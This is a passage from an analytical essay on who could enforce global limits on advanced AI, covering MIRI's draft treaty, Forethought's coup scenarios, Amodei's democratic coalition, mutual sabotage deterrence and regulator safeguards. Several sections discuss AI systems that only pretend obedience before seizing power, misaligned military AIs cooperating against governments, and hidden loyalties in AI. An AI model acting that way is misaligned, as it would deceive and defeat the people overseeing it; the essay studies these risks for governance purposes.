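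Drago and Laine mainly fear what they call the intelligence curse. If AI does most of the work, states and companies no longer need people and have less reason to look after them. A central authority that controlled all advanced AI would make this worse, because it would control most of the economy too. They therefore reject a plan by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body to decide who may train models above a certain size, even when individual countries objected. They note that PauseAI concedes that centralising AI could make a takeover more likely.

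They also expect that a deadly attack by terrorists using AI, or by an AI system acting alone, would lead governments to adopt the centralising measures they oppose, which are politically impossible today. People who care mainly about liberty therefore have a reason to support safety technology. Drago and Laine expected little change after an incident without major loss of life. That roughly fits the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack so far, because Amodei's proposals are not yet law.

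The plan depends on how fast AI improves. In a footnote, Drago and Laine accept that if a rogue AI could make itself far more powerful very quickly, the priority would be to ensure that nobody ever created one. They think slower improvement is more likely, in which case other people's AI could help resist a rogue AI. But alignment research and better defences both take time, so some capability restraint may be necessary for the defences to be ready.

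### Bostrom on preventive surveillance

Bostrom stops short of proposing total surveillance, although Drago and Laine present him as proposing it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and no punishment could deter them, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they could not remove all the glass and metal. They would therefore have to notice preparations for an attack and intervene in time.

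Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, questions whether many people want a global catastrophe and whether technology has to keep advancing.

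Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's income.

The officers matter for the argument about human refusal because any of them could object to what they saw or tell someone about it. In a country of 50 million people, if the AI flagged one person in 10,000 at any moment, 5,000 officers would have to be on duty, and covering every hour of the week would take about 21,000. If AI did the reviewing too, it would replace nearly all of them.

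Bostrom treats this capacity as dangerous in itself. It could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Waiting for a threat to appear before building the system might also be unsafe, since it would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. A government could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls that "turnkey totalitarianism" and says it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use and showing officials only the information they need. He also thinks that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. He gives no overall verdict, but suggests that governments might begin with targeted measures such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories.

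Bostrom's argument for watching everyone applies to AI only if dangerous AI is easy to make. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes it more like enriching uranium than building his hypothetical bomb from a battery and some glass. He thinks restricting materials works well against some threats of that kind. He also mentions AI as a possible source of a different problem, in which states are tempted to strike first. The remedy for that is stronger cooperation between states, and he thinks more domestic surveillance might make such conflicts worse.

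### Whether limits must be broad and permanent

The weakest part of the argument against enforcement is the assumption that effective limits must be broad and permanent. As long as dangerous models need large data centres, an enforcer can concentrate on the data centres and leave home computers alone. But the longer a limit lasts, the broader it has to become. If the number of chips needed for a given model fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. The enforcer could try to slow that fall by restricting research, but then it would have to watch researchers as well as chips.

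Some recent proposals call for temporary limits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company that would resume training if others did not follow. This pause would need no outside enforcer because the company would be restraining itself.

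Other plans would last much longer. In Axios' *First look* (2026), one advocate of a verified US-China slowdown spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wanted an "indefinite" international moratorium. The case against enforcing these plans is much stronger than the case against enforcing a two-year limit on the largest training runs.

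Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that even a complete stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about a technology as valuable as AI. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that humanity would lose AI's benefits for good. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a permanent enforcer, because development could resume while the enforcer kept its records and its power to switch off chips. Inspectors can unclip a sensor from a power cable when an agreement ends, but a lock built into a chip remains for as long as the chip is in use. The fear of a permanent enforcer would therefore apply much less to a short limit that relied on sensors and inspectors than to one that relied on locks.

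## The view that unlimited development concentrates power more

Supporters of limits reply that these critics compare an enforcement regime with today's world, which would change if development continued. They think the fair comparison is with the end of an unrestrained race, when one company or state might have AI so much better than everyone else's that nobody could resist it, or AI systems might have escaped human control. Either outcome would destroy the liberty that the critics want to protect.

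By that standard, power is still widely spread. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. The AI industry is more concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But a large market share does not let a company overthrow a government, so people who hold this view have to explain how a lead in AI could turn into political power.

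### How AI could help a few people seize power

The fullest explanation is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It acknowledged that such systems would have to be far more advanced than those of April 2025.

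Like the critics of enforcement, Forethought worries that AI will replace people who could refuse orders, including soldiers. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose robots obeyed only him would not have to win anyone over. He would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. After the coup, he could use AI to replace anyone who went on strike, and even the allies who had helped him.

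This danger would exist even if no one built enforcement AI. An ordinary government might automate its army because it feared a rival would do so first. In one of Forethought's examples, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority.

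Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties, but a leader with exclusive access to the strongest AI might not need such loyalties. Forethought expects fewer organisations to have access, because fewer will be able to afford frontier development and governments may merge the remaining projects for security. It also expects fewer people within each project to be able to use the best systems. For example, a company might reasonably withhold an AI system with expert hacking skills from the public and most of its staff, while its chief executive demands unrestricted access. Once AI does most of the research, few employees may know what the system can do.

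### How a short lead could grow

The leading AI companies are usually only a few months apart. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that this gap could become huge if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

Suppose one company automates its research three months before its nearest rival, and automation makes research ten times as fast. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 30. The rival then automates and speeds up by the same amount. It is still three months behind, but that gap now equals 30 months of progress at the old pace. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in ability keeps growing.

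The tenfold speed-up is only an assumption. AI researchers still need chips for their experiments, and some experiments take a long time however quickly someone designs them. If research became only 1.5 times as fast, the same lead would be worth four and a half months of progress, which would hardly be enough to overpower anyone. Rivals might also catch up by copying the leader's methods. Cotra herself says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

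Forethought adds that a leader could protect its position by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects. A leading company or state that controlled an enforcement regime could also use it to protect its position, because the regime would restrict and disable projects legally.

One way to stop a single company from dominating is to keep several at the same level. But Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. Capability restraint could avoid this trade-off by slowing the research. The waiting period that Amodei proposes might help, because every company would progress more slowly and a three-month lead would be less of an advantage.

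Cotra suggests two other measures. Companies would have to sell the public any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first would conflict with keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. Both would need an outside party to check that companies complied, so even a policy aimed only at companies' power requires some verification. But the checks could be limited to a few known developers, which is much narrower than searching everywhere for secret projects.

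### Whether a company could overpower a state

A company with a large enough lead might gain power over a government that depended on its products. Cotra expects police forces and armies to need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's systems were far better than the rest, the government would have to rely on them, and the company could train them to put its chief executive's orders first. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

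Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates AI research, then most other work, and replaces its own employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories run by robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which disable key officials and soldiers. Building an army in secret is nearly impossible today because so many people have to take part over a long time, but almost nobody takes part in this scenario.

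The company would still need land, electricity and raw materials, and a government that saw the factories going up could act while it was still stronger. In 2026, the United States made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. But a government would have to know that it was falling behind, and Forethought noted in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. A government that intervened might also take over the project and gain exclusive access itself. Forethought therefore advises against merging AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

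The people who seized power might lose it to their own AI systems. Forethought thinks that plotters could use AI systems that only pretended to be obedient, and that such a coup might succeed until those systems took over. Cotra similarly suggests that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if they had different goals.

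### The agreement that MIRI proposes

If the danger comes from superintelligence, preventing anyone from building it would protect people from both a dominant company and uncontrollable AI. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe many of its numbers as guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

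Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would govern it, and the council's only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus and could add members later. It would appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, to run a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

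The draft has three levels of control over new training runs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to submit its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to give written permission.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

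The upper limit is low. MIRI considered DeepSeek-V3 close to the state of the art in August 2025, and training it took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

States would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower training limit, or two years to reach the upper one. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and every transfer would need its approval. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor how owners use the chips, and the council might be able to switch chips off remotely. Owners would have to turn off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

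MIRI would also restrict research, to stop better algorithms from undermining the training limits. The ban would cover more efficient training methods, better AI chips and new approaches to general AI, but not research on specific applications. The United States and China could check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and tracking where people with relevant experience live and work.

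A state that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at short notice. If the council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Because the council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. But both would also run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns.

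If sanctions and other pressure failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyber attacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or was about to try. But the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as such an attempt, so training a translation model above them could count. The member would have to explain its action publicly, keep it proportionate and stop when the threat had gone. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The council would review the action, but the member could act before the council had approved it.

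The agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests that states might lift the limits once alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree that their methods work for superintelligence. States would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. They could add conditions, such as a solution to power concentration. A state could leave earlier by giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and the equipment for making more. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

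### What MIRI says about abuse

The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* directly addresses the fear of authoritarianism. MIRI admits that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argues that the default path "carries far greater authoritarianism risk". On that path, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. If the superintelligence obeyed them, they could gain unrivalled military and economic power and perhaps keep it permanently. A ban would give other people time to create institutions that could prevent this.

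This comparison applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence that does what its owners want, and MIRI doubts that developers are on course to do that. MIRI's main argument for the treaty is still the danger of extinction. Someone who thinks alignment will be fairly easy might find the argument about power more persuasive.

MIRI also compares its treaty with a race in which nobody does much to prevent a takeover. Forethought proposes letting development continue while companies share access to strong AI with several independent groups, auditors check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and no single person can command enough military AI for a coup. These measures might fail, and a determined leader could remove some of them, but they do not require a worldwide search for chips. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to show that it is safer than a race with these protections, which is harder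 than showing it is safer than a race without them.

MIRI says much less about how to prevent abuse of the treaty itself. It suggests controls shared between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency, and points out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. That precedent shows that much of the machinery exists, but it does little to reassure people who worry about how governments will use it. The draft does contain some specific protections, such as requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and allowing a researcher's home country to supervise interviews.

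### Whether the treaty body could become the overwhelming power

One objection is that a body able to stop everyone else's AI would itself be the dominant power the treaty is supposed to prevent. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Director-General could immediately tighten the training limits or expand the research ban for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The council might be able to disable chips anywhere, and its members could track leading researchers' movements and attack projects they considered illegal.

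The technical body would find it hard to seize these powers, because the council can dismiss its head and either the United States or China can veto its decisions. The greater danger is that the two governments might act together against everyone else. They could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need permission from both, and Brazil could not escape their control by leaving the treaty.

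A defender of the treaty can reply that the regime does not need to own advanced AI. Data centres could stay in private hands, and members would need the owners' consent to access models trained by other members. This would separate the regulator from the developers. If the ban worked, nobody, including the enforcers, would have a superintelligence, so the enforcers would lack the overwhelming advantage that a company might have if it won the race to build one. They could stop a country from training a model, but they would still need people to govern that country.

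This reply is strongest if states adopt the treaty while AI is still fairly weak. The ban would not remove existing models, and the enforcers could use the best of them for surveillance. The technical body could also demand copies of models trained between the two limits, at any stage of training. The enforcers' advantage over other countries would be small if everyone had similar models, but much larger if the enforcers had kept their strongest models private before the ban.

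The problem could also return when the ban ends. MIRI suggests a globally monitored project as a condition for lifting the limits, and that project might be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its leaders could then have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, while other countries had spent years without building anything comparable. The council would need to settle who controls the project before it begins, and the draft does not explain how.

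## The view that the strongest states should enforce limits

The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted at MIRI would work only if the United States and China agreed to run it together. Some writers doubt that rivals will reach such an agreement in time, and would rely on the power of the strongest states instead. Amodei and others want a coalition of democracies to get so far ahead in AI that it can set terms for everyone else. Under a different proposal, rival states would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks too dangerous.

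### Setting terms from a position of strength

The two best-known plans for a coalition date from 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and build powerful AI first. It would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, and admit more countries until its opponents had little reason to stay out. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a project led by the US government. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of AI's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on who could build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also hoped that the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith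 calls "burning a lead".

Amodei designed the entente mainly to defend democracy, but a coalition that controlled the chip supply could also enforce limits on AI. It could demand safety tests from any country that wanted chips, without setting up a world body. Its first members would be allies that already share intelligence. It would not have to convince sceptical governments that AI is dangerous, because they could not race without chips. The tools of enforcement would also stay under elected governments and independent courts, whereas MIRI's treaty would give an authoritarian government a veto.

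Amodei has since developed the plan and changed part of it. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still argued that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies, and doubted most international cooperation on AI. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out terms of membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, coordinate their rules on dangerous models and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

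Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he still wanted democracies to stay ahead of China. Unless China also slows down, democracies can therefore slow down only as much as their lead allows. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes their lead in compute as substantial. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip controls that protect this lead, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

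The plan's main weakness is that the coalition has to win a race before it can set terms, and racing is one of the reasons people fear losing control of AI. Denying chips to China would not stop an American system from escaping. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the 2024 version of the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that the closer the race between two rivals is, the more reason they have to call a truce. Cooperation could help both get transformative AI at about the same time, so that neither could dominate the other.

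Superiority would also let the coalition do much more than enforce safety. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. People may support that aim, but it is separate from preventing loss of control, and a government that submitted to the coalition's safety rules would have to expect further demands. Members would also be vulnerable to pressure. A country that left would lose its access to chips, so whoever controlled the supply could use it to influence an ally's trade or foreign policy.

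The coalition's democratic institutions might not prevent this. Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding, and that AI tools need so few people to operate them that governments may be able to get around the remaining safeguards. His June essay suggests giving courts or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

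Those rules would not cover an attack on a foreign data centre, which might never come before a court. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that few members of Congress may hear of such an operation. A US president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or inform the committees afterwards and explain the delay. A 2014 bill that never became law would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, but defined that as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI system disabling a data centre in an afternoon would not have met that definition.

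Rivals may also see a defensive coalition as a threat. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which arms itself in response. China's reaction to his September proposal fits this description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal an attempt to blunt China's advance. The newspaper speaks for a government with a stake in the matter, but the coalition would have to overcome that government's suspicion.

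### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the pursuit of superiority. They criticise an official US commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily spot the project's data centre, and that China would not wait to see whether the Americans dominated it or lost control of their AI.

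They think the threat of attack could keep every state from trying to gain dominance through AI, because a state that tried would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

This threat could restrain even a government that dismisses the danger of losing control. Other states are in danger if a rival loses control of its AI, and the rival may be able to dominate them if it keeps control, so they have a reason to stop the project in either case. They don't need a treaty or a shared inspectorate to do it. MAIM would also restrain the strongest state, whereas the coalition plan leaves that state free to decide when it has gone far enough.

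Hendrycks and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe measures:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read a developer's internal messages and break into employees' phones to find out what it is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment.
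3. **Open cyber attacks.** Hackers delete code or shut down cooling systems and power plants.
4. **Physical attacks.** A state strikes a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
5. **Wider hostilities.** A state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and want states to build up their cyber capabilities to avoid resorting to such attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar regime and adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police their own developers.

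Sabotage can partly replace trust. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's two countries, a country should hold back only if it is more than about 63% sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose it is only 40% sure, but could disable the rival's project if the rival raced. It should then hold back if the sabotage has at least a 39% chance of working, because that brings the chance that the rival either holds back or is stopped to about 63%. This calculation leaves out retaliation and sabotage of the country's own project.

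### What could upset the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed in March 2025 that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Companies have continued to race since then, so the threat of attack has not yet stopped the competition. Governments may not believe that any project is close to giving its owner dominance, or they may not believe that their rivals would attack.

Deterrence works only if rivals can identify the dangerous project in time. A giant data centre is easy to find, but its exterior does not reveal whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to run AI systems that design their own successors. At the tenfold research speed in Cotra's example, which Hendrycks and colleagues also consider, if a government spent a month checking its intelligence, its rival would make ten months' worth of progress in that time, but attacking immediately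 might destroy a harmless business.

The threat also has to be clear, and covert sabotage makes that difficult. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for attackers. But a developer that blames a software bug will fix it and try again, without learning that it has crossed a rival's limit. A government that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. To reduce such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step in the escalation means and to make their willingness to attack widely known. That would make the warning clearer, but it would not show who carried out an attack.

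Under this view, states must also remain vulnerable to sabotage. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long and raise its cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommend an understanding that no state will try to build one. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain exposed to retaliation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

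Computer defences would be much harder to limit, because companies need them against criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be able to keep out terrorists, but consider it impractical to keep out a superpower. AI that became very good at finding and repairing security flaws could change that. A rival that saw its chance of successful sabotage disappearing would have a reason to attack early, so better security could make the standoff more dangerous for a time. Hendrycks and colleagues also list stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a covert measure, but a state that did this would acquire the AI it was trying to contain.

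Mutual sabotage would spread power more widely than a single dominant coalition, but only among states that can retaliate. The United States and China might hesitate to attack each other, but either could disable a laboratory in Brazil with little fear of the consequences. Weaker countries would have as little say over the limits as under MIRI's treaty. States could also use their ability to break into foreign computers for purposes unrelated to AI. Even among equally powerful states, the most suspicious one would set the limit, because any capable rival that considered a project unacceptable could sabotage it.

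For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest using AI auditors, as Baker and colleagues do, and also mention "joint off-switches". With these additions, the plan needs much of the verification and shared control that it first seemed to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

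### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade rivals not to start a preventive war, an attack made now because waiting seems worse. Rivals might fear that powerful AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest call the worst use of that advantage "trampling", when one country threatens another's survival. They are not sure that AI could give anyone this much power, since the leading country would also have to make nuclear retaliation almost harmless. But a government might still attack because it feared the possibility.

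The leader's own government might not be running the project. When DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows when fear would lead to war. A rival should attack if

chance of being trampled × loss from being trampled > loss from war

Suppose that war would be a fifth as bad for the rival as being trampled. The rival should then attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to trample its rivals, the overall chance is 15%, and the rival should wait. If the first two chances rise to 90%, the overall chance is almost 49%. To prevent an attack, the United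 States would then have to persuade the rival that the third chance was below about 25%.

Promises may not be enough to do that. An aggressive government keeps a promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination, and that gain might be enormous. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. An aggressive government could spend it, wait until it had the advantage, and then use that advantage. Even a president who sincerely promises restraint may be out of office when the AI is ready, or may become more ambitious once victory is easy.

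Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures, none of which would be enough alone. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes and give it more say over the use of force. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems are trained to follow. But training does not reliably make AI follow such rules, and rivals would also need evidence that any secret systems had the same rules.

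Patell and Guest's more ambitious ideas would make trampling harmful to the United States or physically difficult. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. Each idea would need safeguards against false signals, and the United States could undermine the last two by secretly building weapons without the restrictions. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

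A state that also wanted to enforce limits on AI would find it even harder to reassure its rivals. If its military AI always respected other countries' sovereignty, it would refuse to help shut down an illegal data centre in one of them. The state could make an exception for dangerous AI projects, but this would hardly reassure a rival if the same state decided which projects were dangerous.

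## The view that safeguards can contain the enforcer

Other supporters of limits would rather not depend on one state's judgement about which AI projects are dangerous. They accept that an enforcer would be powerful, but think that laws, institutions and equipment can keep it from using its power for anything other than enforcing the limits. They start from the idea that an authority can control how others use a technology without having the technology.

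### Regulating without building

Besides the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Carlsmith cites the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines without making them. A similar system for AI within one country would require a company to submit a safety case, a documented argument that its system will be safe enough, before a potentially dangerous stage of development. Officials with no part in the AI race would assess the safety case and approve or refuse the next step. They would keep each company's secrets from the others, so the companies could go on competing.

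Carlsmith is partly answering the policy analyst Dean Ball. As Carlsmith reads him, Ball thinks restraint leads to centralisation because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that aircraft and drugs also require constant experiments, which many competing companies carry out under regulation.

A regulator that builds nothing may know too little to judge what others build. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. The FAA can also inspect an airliner without owning one, but an enforcer that uses AI to audit code and search for hidden projects needs capable AI of its own. It could restrict itself to narrow software, such as programs that detect AI training from a chip's power use, but those programs cannot assess a developer's case that its system is safe.

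The United States already has a process for checking how dangerous AI models are that can also give the government access to powerful hacking tools. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. The order calls for restrictions on how officials use the models, but leaves the details to the agencies.

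### An approval request between rivals

Carlsmith thinks the regulator is much harder to separate from the developer when the developers belong to rival states. Suppose an international body with American and Chinese staff decides whether AI development may proceed, and an American company asks it for permission to train a model that could do much of the work of designing its successor.

The company's safety case depends on how it trains the model, so the reviewers have to see its training methods. American officials expect some reviewers to work for China, openly or secretly, and the methods to reach Beijing soon. Within one country, a regulator can choose neutral staff and the courts can punish leakers, but no authority can do that for both the United States and China.

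A leak would also weaken the limit on AI development. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would take about 27 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. If the project's methods also needed four times as much compute as the American ones, it would take about 43 months, so leaking the American methods would save it 16 months. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, so the real times could be longer, but every review could still help a secret project catch up sooner.

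If the company withholds its methods, the reviewers have to either approve a model they cannot judge or refuse permission. Chinese and American reviewers would each have a reason to refuse a company from the other country, since that would hold back a competitor, so even an honest refusal would look suspicious.

Approval creates another problem, because China would then face a more capable model under American control. China could demand a share in running the model in return for its consent. If the United States agreed, the body that judged the AI would also help to control it, so the two roles would no longer be separate.

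Carlsmith suggests several possible ways around this but doesn't claim that any would work. The states could share their technical secrets freely, but the leading state would give up its advantage in methods, and its security agencies would probably object. AI might help reviewers learn whether a model was safe without learning how to build it. The states might also find evaluators who are more neutral.

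### What each safeguard would prevent

A regulator could misuse its powers of surveillance and its authority to shut down people's computers even if it never acquires advanced AI. Carlsmith suggests several independent oversight bodies, expiry dates and transparency. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds measures for governments that use AI in policing, intelligence and war, such as requiring several parties to authorise an action.

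Safeguards like these can take the form of legal promises, which work as long as officials obey them, or technical barriers, which make an abuse difficult even for officials who are willing to break the law. Most can take either form:

| Safeguard | Abuse it should prevent | Legal promise | Technical barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Using the system against critics or ordinary businesses | A law that limits monitoring to large AI projects | Sensors that measure only a data centre's power use |
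| Confidential checking | Stealing a developer's secrets | A duty of secrecy for inspectors | Computers that release only the result of a check |
| Independent oversight bodies | Concealing improper orders | Courts or legislators with a right to see records | Logs that operators cannot alter, with automatic alerts to an outside body |
| Published rules | Favouring some developers over others | A duty to publish limits and explain decisions | None, because only people can decide to publish |
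| Expiry dates | Keeping emergency powers after the emergency | A law that lapses unless legislators renew it | Locks that release the chips on a set date unless several parties extend them |
| Separate watching, judging and stopping | Inventing a breach in order to punish someone | Different agencies for each job | Shutdown commands that need keys from different bodies |

Logs could make an AI enforcer easier to supervise than a human one. Forethought points out that AI systems record what they do automatically and often reason in writing, so other AI systems can search the records for suspicious behaviour. It wants the US government to keep full logs of its AI use and send warnings to a special court or a congressional committee. AI companies are badly placed to do this themselves because government contracts often forbid them to keep data.

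The American review process shows why published rules matter. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large companies had read it, while open-source developers mostly had to guess at its contents, as Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) explains. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered or even who could see it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers can do little to contest the NSA's decision that a model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard.

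Some of this secrecy may be justified, since publishing a hacking test could help people cheat on it or learn from it. A government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the threshold and the consequences of crossing it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have agencies publish, within six months, a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would check whether companies complied, so the officials who wrote the rules would not be the only ones applying them.

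Expiry dates make officials justify a power again, but they don't guarantee that it will end. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set expiry dates for several surveillance powers. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending others until 2020, when it let them lapse.

Compliance locks would complicate expiry dates further. If the licensing agency closed, every locked chip would soon stop working, so the owners would have a strong reason to ask for the agency to continue. To avoid this, manufacturers would have to design the locks to release the chips when the agreement ended. But a developer might then try to free its chips early by tampering with their clocks.

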